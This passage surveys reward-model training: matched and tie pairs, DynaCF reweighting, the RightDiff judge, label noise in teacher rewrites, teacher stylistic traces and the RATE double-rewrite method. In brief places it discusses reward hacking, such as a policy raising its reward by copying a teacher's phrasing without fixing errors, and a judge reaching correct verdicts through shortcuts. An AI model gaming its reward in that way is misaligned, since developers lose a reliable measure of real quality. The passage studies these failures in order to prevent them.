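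The experiment that matters most for matched pairs compared five versions of Crome. One used only the single-attribute edits, and the others added off-topic ties, paraphrase ties, causally aligned ties, or a mixture of off-topic and causally aligned ties. The version without ties did worst on both RewardBench and reWordBench. Off-topic ties gave the best RewardBench average, and causally aligned ties gave the best result on reWordBench. This fits the concern about off-topic ties, since causally aligned ties teach the model to ignore differences in style between two relevant answers, which is closer to what reWordBench tests.

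The comparison shows that Crome's edits strengthen the link between quality and the reward, but that Crome also needs ties to weaken the link between spurious features and the reward. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides the field into methods that do the first, such as Crome, and methods that do the second, such as RRM, so it describes only half of what Crome does.

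The experiment shows that adding off-topic ties to the edited pairs helps, but nobody trained a model on the original pairs and ties without the edits, so it doesn't show how much the edits add. RRM comes closest, with off-topic ties and no edits, but it also has the eight mixed pairs per prompt. The accuracy gains on Safety and Reasoning suggest that the edits help, because topic matching teaches a model little about harmful content or faulty steps.

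### Using edits as probes

Edits can also help with invariance without becoming training pairs. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find the ordinary pairs that teach a reward model to rely on style, and then reduces the influence of those pairs. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, make the edits by substituting phrases and standardizing surface features such as formatting, verbosity, tone and stock expressions. A check keeps only versions that stay close to the original, and in mathematics and code the edits must preserve the numbers and other key elements.

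Take a chosen response with heavy Markdown formatting that scores 1.2 points above the rejected one. The method removes the formatting and scores the pair again with the reward model in its current state. If the lead falls to 0.7, the pair has a sensitivity of 0.5, the size of the change. If the rejected response moves ahead, the method adds a further penalty. With several edited versions, it averages the results. The pair's Bradley–Terry loss then gets a weight of

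weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

which is 0.5 in this case. A pair whose lead changes by 0.9 points or more has the minimum weight of 0.1. The edited response serves only for measurement, and no loss tells the model to score the two versions equally. This makes an imperfect edit less harmful than a mistaken tie, because the worst it can do is to reduce the weight of a good pair.

Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on HelpSteer3, a human-labelled preference dataset, and tested them on RM-Bench. The figures are accuracy in percent.

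| Base model | Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Bradley–Terry | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Bradley–Terry | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 |

Accuracy improved most where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, and fell very little where the right answer did. Style had misled the smaller model on the first kind of item, and training raised its accuracy there only to 50 percent, which is what guessing would give. Gains on other benchmarks were smaller. On RewardBench 2, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 63.5 to 66.1 percent and the 8-billion-parameter model from 67.9 to 68.0 percent.

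The smaller model's overall accuracy depended heavily on when the researchers computed the sensitivities. Computing them once, before training, gave 66.4 percent, below the 69.0 percent from ordinary training. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7 percent, and updating them throughout training gave 73.1 percent. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so its reactions to the edits poorly predict which pairs will cause trouble later. This is also a reason not to filter a dataset just once by how much its responses differ in style.

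The method can detect only the spurious features that its rules alter, whereas off-topic ties need no list of features. It edits only the chosen response, so it misses cases where the style of the rejected response affects the reward gap. It also measures the size of the change but not its direction. If removing the formatting increases the chosen response's lead, the pair loses weight even though the model had preferred the response in spite of its formatting.

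### Naming the differences before judging

RightDiff, the generative reward model from Chen and colleagues, writes out the differences between two responses and marks each one as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, which usually includes length and formatting. It turns the material differences into criteria, judges both responses on each criterion, and then picks the better one. The two responses can be unrelated, so nobody has to create a pair that differs in only one respect.

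A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, wrote the demonstrations. For the second stage, the researchers gave it only the prompt and the list of differences, not the two responses, to keep it from choosing a response first and then writing criteria to justify the choice. They discarded demonstrations that disagreed with the original label or misquoted a response. They then trained RightDiff on 50,000 demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that the model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

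During reinforcement learning, a judgment earns

reward = (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × alignment

where alignment measures how well the stated differences and criteria match the reference list from the demonstrations. Suppose the reference list has three items and the model states five. Only the first three count, and each can match only one reference item. If their match scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0, alignment is 1.5/3 = 0.5. The limit stops the model from listing everything it can think of, and one-to-one matching stops it from covering several items with one vague remark.

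The ablations show the effect of counting only the verdict. In the table, an unsupported verdict is a correct verdict that the model reached without evidence matching the reference list.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Unsupported correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
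| Reinforcement learning on verdict and alignment | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding only the verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench, lowered it on RM-Bench and nearly doubled the share of unsupported verdicts. So writing out reasons does not by itself keep a model from using shortcuts. The improvement on RM-Bench is better evidence than the drop to 5.1 percent, because RM-Bench scores only the verdict, while the training reward favours the same kind of match that the 5.1 percent measure counts.

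Chen and colleagues report that RightDiff averages 81.1 percent over the two benchmarks and claim that it surpasses all open-source reward models. It does surpass those in their comparison, but they left out Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model from 2024 that averages 81.3 percent on the figures in *DynaCF*. A policy trained with DPO on pairs labelled by RightDiff had a length-controlled win rate of 42.5 percent on AlpacaEval, one percentage point higher than a policy trained with a Skywork reward model.

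RightDiff also has to write its full evaluation before each verdict, which makes it slower than a scalar model. Because it compares two responses instead of scoring one, best-of-64 sampling would take at least 63 evaluations for every prompt.

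## When the rewritten response is not better

A preference pair can be labelled by judgement or by construction. In the first case, a person or a model reads both responses and decides which is better. In the second, the developer asks the teacher for a better or worse version of a response and assumes that the teacher succeeded. RMBoost's preset labels are constructed this way, as are those of Xu and colleagues, who treated every edit by Claude as an improvement. A constructed label requires no work beyond the rewrite, but it is wrong whenever the teacher fails to make the response better or worse as asked.

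### How constructed labels go wrong

The table shows five ways a repair can fail. In each row the label marks the teacher's version as better.

| Failure | Original response | Teacher's version |
|---|---|---|
| No real change | L[0] gives the last element of the list. | L[0] gives the last element of the list. |
| Cosmetic change | L[0] gives the last element of the list. | **L[0]** gives the last element of the list. |
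| New error | 45 minutes is 0.45 hours, so a train that covers 60 km in that time travels at 133 km/h. | 45 minutes is 0.75 hours, so a train that covers 60 km in that time travels at 45 km/h. |
| Faulty reference answer | All twelve months have 28 days. | Only February has 28 days. |
| True tie (the user asked for an example of a mammal) | A whale is a mammal. | A bat is a mammal. |

These failures do different amounts of harm. The unchanged pair does none, because identical responses get identical scores and produce no update. The responses in the cosmetic pair differ in only one attribute, as they should in a good matched pair, but that attribute is bold type. In the train example, the teacher corrects the conversion but then multiplies where it should divide, so the pair ranks one wrong speed above another. In the months example, the teacher gets the answer wrong and changes a true statement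 to match it, which reverses the label.

The mammal pair should be a tie. If the labels of such pairs were random, they would cancel out over many pairs. But a procedure that only repairs responses always labels the teacher's version as better, so the reward model can learn to score whatever those versions have in common more highly. This can also happen when the labels are correct.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often a strong model fails to carry out such instructions. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about a reference document. Its instructions called for a single flaw of a chosen type in a chosen turn of one conversation, and no flaws in the other. GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately, so neither is an edit of the other, but their labels come from the instructions, as with rewritten pairs.

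GPT-5.5 then checked its own work while able to see the intended labels. Of 1,200 planned pairs, it rejected 6 because the plan was inconsistent and 163 because the conversations did not follow the plan, for example by putting the flaw in the wrong turn or adding a second one. It rejected another 210 because a turn that should have been accurate contained a claim the document did not support. That left 821 pairs, or 68 percent. In biomedicine, the last check removed 101 of 344 pairs.

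The "disorganized" flaw was especially hard to produce, since the answer had to contain the right facts in a muddled order without looking obviously bad. About three quarters of these pairs failed the second check because most attempts were too muddled or not muddled enough. A teacher asked to make a response slightly less organized would face the same difficulty.

In many of the rejected pairs, the conversation meant to be better may still have been better, since one unsupported claim may not outweigh the flaw planned for the other. Editing a single sentence also leaves fewer chances for error than writing a whole conversation. So the failure rate for small edits is probably below 32 percent, though the judge in RMBoost disagreed with about a quarter of its preset labels.

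### What wrong labels cost

Suppose a share e of the labels is flipped at random, and let g be the score of the truly better response minus the score of the worse one. The average Bradley–Terry loss is then

average loss = −(1 − e) log σ(g) − e log σ(−g)

Its slope with respect to g is σ(g) − (1 − e). The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when the model's probability for the better response equals the share of correct labels:

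best gap = log((1 − e) / e)

At the start of training the gap is 0, and every pair pushes it with strength 0.5. Correct labels push it up and flipped labels push it down, so the average push is 0.5 × (1 − 2e). The last column gives this average as a share of the push when every label is correct.

| Flipped labels | Best score gap | Average push at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No upper limit | 100% |
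| 10% | 2.20 | 80% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 60% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 40% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |

With 10 percent of labels flipped, the gap stops growing at 2.20, where the model gives the better response a probability of 0.9. At that point, each correct label pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.1 and each flipped label pushes it down with a strength of 0.9, so nine correct labels balance one flipped label.

Random flips leave the ranking correct as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels, but they shrink the reward gap between right and wrong answers, and a spurious feature can overturn a smaller gap more easily. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for each paragraph, and a wrong answer is two paragraphs longer than the right one. The wrong answer gains 1 point from its extra length, which outweighs a correctness gap of 0.85 but not one of 2.20.

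However, teachers' mistakes are unlikely to be random. A teacher may repair factual answers almost perfectly and fail at most proofs. If 60 percent of the labels on proofs are wrong, the best gap for proofs is −0.41, and the reward model learns to score the worse proof higher. The overall error rate could still be only 10 percent if proofs are a small part of the dataset.

A wrong label also has a different effect in a matched pair than in an unrelated one. In the two-feature model from earlier, a matched pair might wrongly rank an incorrect one-paragraph answer, (0, 1), above a correct one of the same length, (1, 1). The difference is (−1, 0), so one step from zero lowers the correctness weight by 0.5 and leaves the length weight unchanged. An unrelated pair might wrongly rank (0, 1) above a correct three-paragraph answer, (1, 3). One step from zero then lowers the correctness weight by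 0.5 and the length weight by 1.

Mislabelling the unrelated pair also usefully counteracts a preference for long answers. When the matched pair is mislabelled, the whole update affects correctness, the attribute the pair was built to teach. At the start of training, one mislabelled matched pair exactly cancels one correctly labelled one.

### Scoring the repair in context

Zhou and colleagues supplement the constructed label with the teacher's own score for the repaired response. After the teacher has scored the rejected response, explained its faults and written a repair, they send a further message in the same conversation that includes the old score and asks the teacher to score the repair on the same 1-to-10 scale. They call this self-calibrated scoring. If the teacher gave the L[0] answer a 3 and gives its repair a 9, the pair has a margin of 6.

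They use the margin in training as well as in filtering. Their loss replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error:

loss = (r(chosen) − r(rejected) − margin)²

The reward model should learn to score the L[-1] answer 6 points above the L[0] answer. If the teacher gives both answers the same score, the target difference is 0, and the reward model learns from the pair to ignore the edit.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues had the teacher score the two versions without seeing the old score or the earlier conversation. It often scored them equally or nearly so, apparently because it had trouble detecting small improvements in otherwise identical text. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained each way, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher.

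| Scoring of the repaired pairs | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without context | 94.1 | 43.6 | 76.4 | 88.9 | 75.8 | 60.7 |
| With the old score and conversation | 93.3 | 54.8 | 81.2 | 85.4 | 78.7 | 61.5 |

A model trained with the same loss on the original pairs alone averaged 75.7 on RewardBench. The repairs therefore added almost nothing there unless they were scored in context. On RM-Bench, the repairs raised the average from 59.5 to 60.7 when scored without context and to 61.5 when scored with it.

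The improvement on RewardBench is uneven. Chat-Hard rose by 11.2 points and Safety by 4.8, but Reasoning fell by 3.5.

### A teacher that grades its own edits

One objection is that the teacher is confirming its own work. When it scores the repair, its context already contains the label "non-preferred" for the original response, its own explanation of why that label is right, and the replacement it wrote. In the months example, the mistaken belief that only February has 28 days would produce the explanation, the repair and a high score for the repair, so the score would add no independent evidence that the label is right.

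Tang and colleagues found that models favour labels they constructed themselves, even when they judge the pairs without seeing the earlier conversation. They ranked 21 models by how well each identified the better conversation and the flaw in the other one. GPT-5.5 came second on its own pairs and seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 came third on its own pairs and eleventh on GPT-5.5's, while the order of the other 19 models hardly changed. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, since a model may be good at spotting the kinds of flaws it writes. But a model's approval of a pair it wrote is weaker evidence than approval from a model that had no part in writing it.

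Self-calibrated scoring made the reward model more accurate on tests that Qwen3-14B did not label, so the scores may contain real information about quality. They may also have helped simply by giving more of the repaired pairs a clear margin. Giving every repair the same fixed margin would help separate these explanations, because a fixed margin does not depend on any judgement of the individual edit. The drop in Reasoning is consistent with a teacher that approves faulty corrections in mathematics and code, but a single comparison cannot establish the cause.

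Overconfident scores do more harm under the squared loss than under the Bradley–Terry loss. At a gap of 0, a pair with a margin of 6 produces a gradient six times as large as a pair with a margin of 1 under the squared loss, while the Bradley–Terry gradients are equal. If the teacher is wrong about February and gives its repair a 9, that pair has more influence than a correct but modest improvement.

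### How large a margin to require

A repair must raise the score by more than a set threshold, and Zhou and colleagues tested five thresholds. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, a threshold of 3 gave the best RewardBench average. The last column below gives the average recalculated from the four categories.

| Threshold | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Printed average | Recalculated average |
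|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 76.9 |
| 1 | 93.9 | 52.9 | 82.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 95.0 | 54.2 | 81.2 | 89.1 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| 3 | 95.0 | 55.0 | 81.8 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| 4 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 83.7 | 89.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The printed average for threshold 0 does not match its category scores, though the averages in the other four rows match theirs. If the category scores are right, raising the threshold from 0 to 3 improved accuracy by 3.3 points, 2.1 of which came from the step from 0 to 1. Reasoning improved most, which would fit Zhou and colleagues' explanation that a low threshold lets in repairs that improved too little. If the printed average is right, at least one category score is wrong, the total gain is only 1.0 point, and a threshold of 1 did slightly worse than 0.

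The evidence for choosing 3 over 2 or 4 is a difference of 0.3 points, which is too small to tell them apart without repeated training runs.

A high threshold also excludes repairs of responses that already scored well. The scale ends at 10 and the score must rise by more than 3, so no repair of a response that scored 7 or more can pass. The remaining repaired pairs all start from responses the teacher considered mediocre or poor, which worsens the shortage of high-quality pairs that repair already causes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that very high thresholds remove the subtle pairs a reward model needs. Consistent with that, Chat-Hard fell from 55.0 to 52.6 at a threshold of 4, though Safety and Reasoning both rose slightly.

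### Hard pairs and mislabelled pairs

In Crome, Srivastava and colleagues drop new pairs that a reward model already judges well. They first train a baseline reward model on the original pairs. They then keep an edited pair only if the baseline gives the labelled winner a probability below 0.8, and a tie pair only if it gives one response a probability above 0.7. Together with other checks, this removes more than three quarters of the roughly eleven new pairs generated for each original one.

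The filter makes training more efficient, because a pair that the model already ranks correctly and confidently produces only a small update. But it keeps pairs with wrong labels along with pairs that would correct a shortcut the baseline has learned, because the baseline can disagree with the label in both cases.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 edited pairs have the wrong label, and the baseline confidently agrees with the label on 60 percent of the correctly labeled pairs but only 5 percent of the wrongly labeled ones. The filter removes the pairs where the baseline confidently agrees, leaving 360 correct pairs and 95 wrong ones. The share of wrong labels rises from 10 to 21 percent, and the best score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.33.

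Srivastava and colleagues also check the quality of the rewrites and give automated fluency scoring as an example. A fluency check would pass "Only February has 28 days". They acknowledge that imperfect edits can introduce noise, but Crome's results on RewardBench show that the noise did not cancel the method's benefits.

Tang and colleagues looked for mislabelled pairs among the hard ones. They rated each pair's difficulty by how well the 21 models did on it, then inspected 120 of the 703 pairs on which the models' results differed. They flagged 17 as noisy or ambiguous, mostly among the most difficult pairs.

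The 14 percent figure is a poor estimate of how many labels mark the wrong response as better. In the ambiguous pairs, only the type of flaw was in doubt, which makes no difference to a reward model. The main text also describes the 120 pairs as a uniform random sample, but according to an appendix, the annotators reviewed a subset already suspected of noise. The procedure may have helped concentrate the flags among hard pairs, because annotators could see the models' verdicts, started with the pairs that most models had gotten wrong, and only skimmed those on which the models agreed with the label.

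A second experiment chose training pairs by difficulty instead of by the annotators' flags. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model as a judge on 100 pairs from the hardest fifth, the next fifth, or the remaining three-fifths, and tested it on pairs that the audit had found clean. The model scored more than twice as high when trained on the easiest group as when trained on the hardest. Wrong labels are one possible reason, but a small model may also learn little from hard pairs whose labels are correct. Tang and colleagues remove the hardest 5 percent of pairs from their benchmark, which excludes some errors but also some of the most informative items.

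A developer can reduce the conflict by using different models to measure difficulty and correctness. If a small reward model ranks a pair against its label but several strong judges agree with the label, the pair is probably worth keeping. If the strong judges also disagree with the label, it is more likely to be wrong.

### Noise in existing preference data

Ordinary preference datasets contain wrong labels too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates their number using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability.

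| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged labels |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 47.77% |

An automated method flagged these labels, and people have not confirmed that they are errors. If 47.77 percent of SHP's labels were flipped at random, the best score gap would be only 0.09, and a reward model could learn almost nothing from the dataset. The large difference between datasets may come partly from the kind of label. Pan and colleagues treat each response as a separate item, which suits the ratings in the first three datasets. HH-RLHF and SHP record comparisons, and a response that lost to an excellent answer may be better than one that beat a terrible answer. Checking responses one at a time would therefore make many of these labels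 look implausible even if every comparison was correct.

Crome starts from UltraFeedback, but UltraFeedback's errors do not necessarily carry over to Crome's edited pairs. If the teacher succeeds in making a response worse, the original is better than the edited version, whether or not it deserved to win its comparison in UltraFeedback. The bridging method of Jiang and colleagues is more vulnerable to these errors because the teacher uses the chosen response as a guide. If that response was chosen by mistake, the teacher may copy its faults into the repair.

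Pan and colleagues also propose a training method that leaves suspicious labels out of the loss. It represents each response as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then excludes the labels that conflict most with the model's scores for similar responses. When the researchers deliberately flipped some training labels, the method raised the share of variance the model explained from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback. On this measure, it beat all the other noise-reduction methods they tested.

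This approach could backfire on matched pairs. Pan and colleagues state that their method relies on similar responses having similar correct labels, and matched pairs break that assumption by design. The L[0] and L[-1] answers would have nearly the same representation but opposite labels, which the method treats as noise. A developer would need to test such a filter on edited data before using it.

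### Choosing a check

Independent judges are the most widely applicable check. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used three of them to build a test for reward models that score the individual steps of agents. Agents are language models that act through software tools. Each item in the test pairs a correct action with a plausible wrong one. In some items, the action labeled wrong is one that differs from a reference solution, but the reference is not always the only valid solution. For example, an agent arranging a meeting might check the calendar before looking up an address, while the reference does the reverse. Both orders work, so the label would record a preference between two equally good actions.

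To catch such cases, Li and colleagues have GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judge whether the chosen action is strictly better. They keep an item if all three judge that it is and discard it if none do. People check a subset of the items with mixed votes. In a random sample of 100 cases that had been through the models, human judgement matched the result in 96. Given the sample size, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 90 and 98 percent.

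The value of a vote depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If each of three judges wrongly approves 10 percent of bad labels and their errors are independent, all three will approve only 0.1 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, they will approve 10 percent, the same as one judge alone. Models trained on similar text probably fall somewhere in between, and several of them could get a trick question about February wrong. Requiring agreement also discards good pairs. If each judge independently rejects 10 percent of correct labels, 27 percent of the correctly labeled pairs are lost.

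When there is a trusted answer, a program is a stronger check than any vote. It can confirm that the original solution to the train problem gives the wrong time and that the repair gives 2.5 hours. This catches new errors and faulty references whenever they change the result, but it misses bad reasoning that reaches the right number. It also can't check an essay or an apology. For factual prose, a developer can have a model compare each claim with a reference document, as Tang and colleagues did, but that check is only as reliable as the model and the document.

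Soft labels keep doubtful pairs and reduce their influence. One version, which Zhou and colleagues tested as an alternative to their own method, turns the teacher's two scores into a target probability:

target = σ(teacher's score for chosen − teacher's score for rejected)

Scores of 8 and 7 give a target of 0.73, which trains the reward model toward a score gap of 1. Equal scores give 0.5, which treats the pair as a tie. On unrelated pairs, these targets raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.8 to 72.5 percent with Qwen3-14B as the teacher and from 70.3 to 71.6 percent with GPT-4o. The method suits true ties and slight improvements, where the teacher's scores are close. It does little about confident mistakes. If the teacher gives the false claim about February a 9 and the true answer a 3, the target for the false claim is 0.998.

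Human checks are too expensive for every pair, but a small random sample can be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. If reviewers find 10 wrong labels in a sample of 100 pairs, the rate in the whole dataset is probably between 6 and 17 percent. Reviewers still need time and relevant knowledge. Tang and colleagues found that checking for unintended errors was the slowest step in biomedicine and finance, where subtle factual disputes required expertise.

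Reviewers can settle the most uncertain labels by checking pairs where the judges disagree. They should also check a random sample of pairs where the judges all agree, because mistakes shared by all the judges never show up as disagreement.

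## Traces the teacher leaves in its rewrites

A reward model can learn a new spurious feature from matched pairs even when every label is right. In RM-Distiller, the repaired response is always the chosen one, and the teacher usually changes more than the fault. It may also correct a spelling mistake, smooth an awkward sentence or add an explanation. If it does so in most repairs, these traces predict the label almost as well as the correction does, and the reward model can lower its loss by learning them.

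The teacher's traces are a different problem from label noise. Removing every mislabelled pair would leave the traces in place, because the edited response would still be the chosen one in all the remaining pairs. Testing on held-out pairs from the same teacher would not reveal the problem, because the traces predict those labels too.

### How a trace gains weight

The two-feature model shows the effect if the second feature is a trace instead of length, which is 1 for text the teacher has edited and 0 for other text. In a repaired pair, the rewrite is then (1, 1) and the original is (0, 0), and one training step gives both features a weight of 0.5. A right answer without the trace now ties with a wrong answer that has it. If the model can recognize the correction in only half of the pairs, the average difference is (0.5, 1), the weights become 0.25 and 0.5, and the wrong answer with the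 trace scores higher.

Traces also do harm when the reward model scores text the teacher never edited. The weights on correctness and on the teacher's traces grow together, so when the score gap in the training pairs reaches 2, correctness accounts for only 1 point. If the rewrites left no traces, correctness would account for both points. The model therefore separates ordinary right and wrong answers by half as much as its training loss suggests. During reinforcement learning, a policy could raise its score by imitating the teacher's phrasing without correcting anything.

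Traces can be easy to detect. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, trained a simple classifier on short sequences of text to tell mathematics problems written by people from rewrites by Qwen3-32B. Given one of each, it would pick out the rewrite about 88 percent of the time. The figure was 80 percent for rewrites by Gemini 3 Flash, although the classifier was not trained on text from that model. These were full rewrites of human text, and a one-word repair to another language model's response leaves much less to detect.

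### Rewriting twice to measure an attribute

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) dealt with the same side effects in *RATE*, a study of finished reward models. They wanted to measure how much an attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, changes a reward model's score when everything else stays the same. Comparing the average scores of long and short responses doesn't isolate the effect of length, because long responses may also be better written. Asking a language model to lengthen or shorten each response gives a closer comparison, but the rewrite changes other things as well.

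One example is a film review full of scrambled words that begins "It wsa great to see" and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, "Great to see", but also repaired the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. RATE has GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it begins with a vowel again. The new version, "It was great to see", keeps the corrected spelling and also scores −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0.

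The method also works when the attribute affects the score. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for politeness and 0.5 points for correct spelling, and the rewriter always corrects spelling.

| Original | Its score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, with spelling mistakes | 5.0 | Blunt, 4.5 | Polite, 5.5 | 5.0 − 4.5 = 0.5 | 5.5 − 4.5 = 1.0 |
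| Blunt, with spelling mistakes | 4.0 | Polite, 5.5 | Blunt, 4.5 | 5.5 − 4.0 = 1.5 | 5.5 − 4.5 = 1.0 |

The errors from single rewrites, −0.5 and +0.5, would cancel in a dataset with equal numbers of polite and blunt originals, but not if only the polite originals had spelling mistakes. Rewriting twice gives the right answer in both cases.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two conditions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. A rewriter that adds an explanation when it makes a text polite, but not when it makes one blunt, violates the first condition. The attribute must also make sense for the text. When GPT-4o was told to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it eventually produced one about clothes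 that were "frustratingly square".

To test RATE, the researchers added spelling mistakes only to reviews that began with a vowel. As the share of misspelled words rose, the estimates from plain averages and from single rewrites moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it. A second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The plain averages were again badly wrong. The estimates from single rewrites stayed near zero but drifted, while RATE's did not drift.

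On leading reward models, plain averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such averages. Their appendix shows eight randomly chosen examples from ELI5, a collection of forum answers, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. With one rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight, by 0.019 on average. With two, it scores higher in five, by 0.002 on average. Most of the apparent reward for length in these examples was therefore a reward for being rewritten by GPT-4o.

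Reward models may still have a length bias. In RM-Bench's chat items, the detailed answers are about nine or ten times as long as the concise ones and contain more information, which is a much larger change than adding a few words.

### Remedies and how well they have held up

The table compares the main remedies using the same two-feature model. The last two columns give the scores after one training step, and "polished" means the answer has the teacher's trace. The ordinary pairs differ in correctness and contain no trace.

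| Training pairs | Average difference (correctness, trace) | Plain right answer | Polished wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs only | (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half repairs, half ordinary pairs | (1, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Half repairs, half degradations | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half repairs, half degradations with a weaker trace (0.5) | (1, 0.25) | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Both responses rewritten | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 |

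RMBoost and Crome balance repairs with degradations, which cancels the teacher's trace only if both kinds of rewrite leave the same trace equally strongly. If a teacher adds caveats when it repairs a response and vague phrases when it degrades one, the reward model can learn to reward caveats and penalize vagueness. Crome's main comparisons vary the tie pairs, so they don't show how much the balance contributes.

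Passing both responses through the teacher applies RATE's idea to training data. In the train problem, the teacher would first correct the whole solution, then put the 0.45 hours back into its corrected version and recalculate. Both solutions would then be in the teacher's prose and differ only in the mistake. The second rewrite requires another call to the teacher and may fail to restore the mistake. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, so price is a minor obstacle. But they tested double rewriting only for measuring reward models, not for training them.

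The two rewrites would also have to be equally thorough. In the retrieval benchmark that Habibullah and colleagues studied, Gemini 3 Flash writes both the right and wrong documents, but it rewrites heavily for the right ones and makes only small changes for the wrong ones. Their classifier could tell right documents from wrong ones 75 percent of the time from style alone.

Using several teachers removes mannerisms that belong to one model, but not habits that language models share. The classifier trained on Qwen text also succeeded on Gemini text, which suggests that there are many shared habits. Habibullah and colleagues tried a related defence by drawing the benchmark's right documents from several prompts. This removed less than two fifths of the advantage a model had gained from training on similarly written pairs.

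Adding ordinary pairs makes the trace less common in the training data but doesn't reduce the weight the reward model gives it, because the teacher edited neither response and the trace is the same in both. If the trace is added length, ordinary pairs can even reinforce it, because the longer response is usually preferred there too. Zhou and colleagues combine repaired and ordinary pairs but report no version trained on the repairs alone, so the benefit of mixing is unknown.

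OffsetBias most directly tests the effect of moving a strong model's style to the losing side. Park and colleagues built 8,504 pairs in which GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a fluent but wrong rejected response. The good responses came from various sources, many of them weaker. The rejected responses were new rather than edited, but they break the same link between a strong model's style and the label. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs and some of an existing model's training data, then merged the two models.

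On EvalBiasBench, the merged model got 14 of the 17 length cases right, up from 7, but only 7 of the 12 familiar-knowledge cases, down from 11. Its total rose from 57 to 62 out of 80. Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces the opposite bias, and they advise against using their own collection alone. RATE's estimates support the warning, since they show less improvement on length than plain averages do and suggest that the new model may penalize complexity.

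### RM-Distiller on handmade cases

EvalBiasBench is a useful check for editing traces because people selected or wrote its cases. A reward model that had learned only to recognize its teacher's edits would improve little on it. Zhou and colleagues compare their full method with Bradley–Terry training on unrelated pairs. The table gives the number of correct cases, calculated from their percentages.

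| Type of case | Cases | GPT-4o, unrelated pairs | GPT-4o, RM-Distiller | Qwen3-14B, unrelated pairs | Qwen3-14B, RM-Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Concreteness | 14 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Empty reference | 13 | 1 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Content continuation | 12 | 8 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Nested instruction | 12 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Familiar knowledge | 12 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
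| All cases (percent) | 80 | 30.0 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 63.8 |

The overall gains of 27.5 and 16.3 points show that the model learned more than its teacher's mannerisms, but the gains came mostly from different types of cases with each teacher. With GPT-4o as the teacher, 14 of the 22 additional correct answers came from the empty-reference and familiar-knowledge cases. With Qwen3-14B, the model did worse on both types and gained mainly on concreteness and continuation. Only the continuation cases improved strongly with both teachers.

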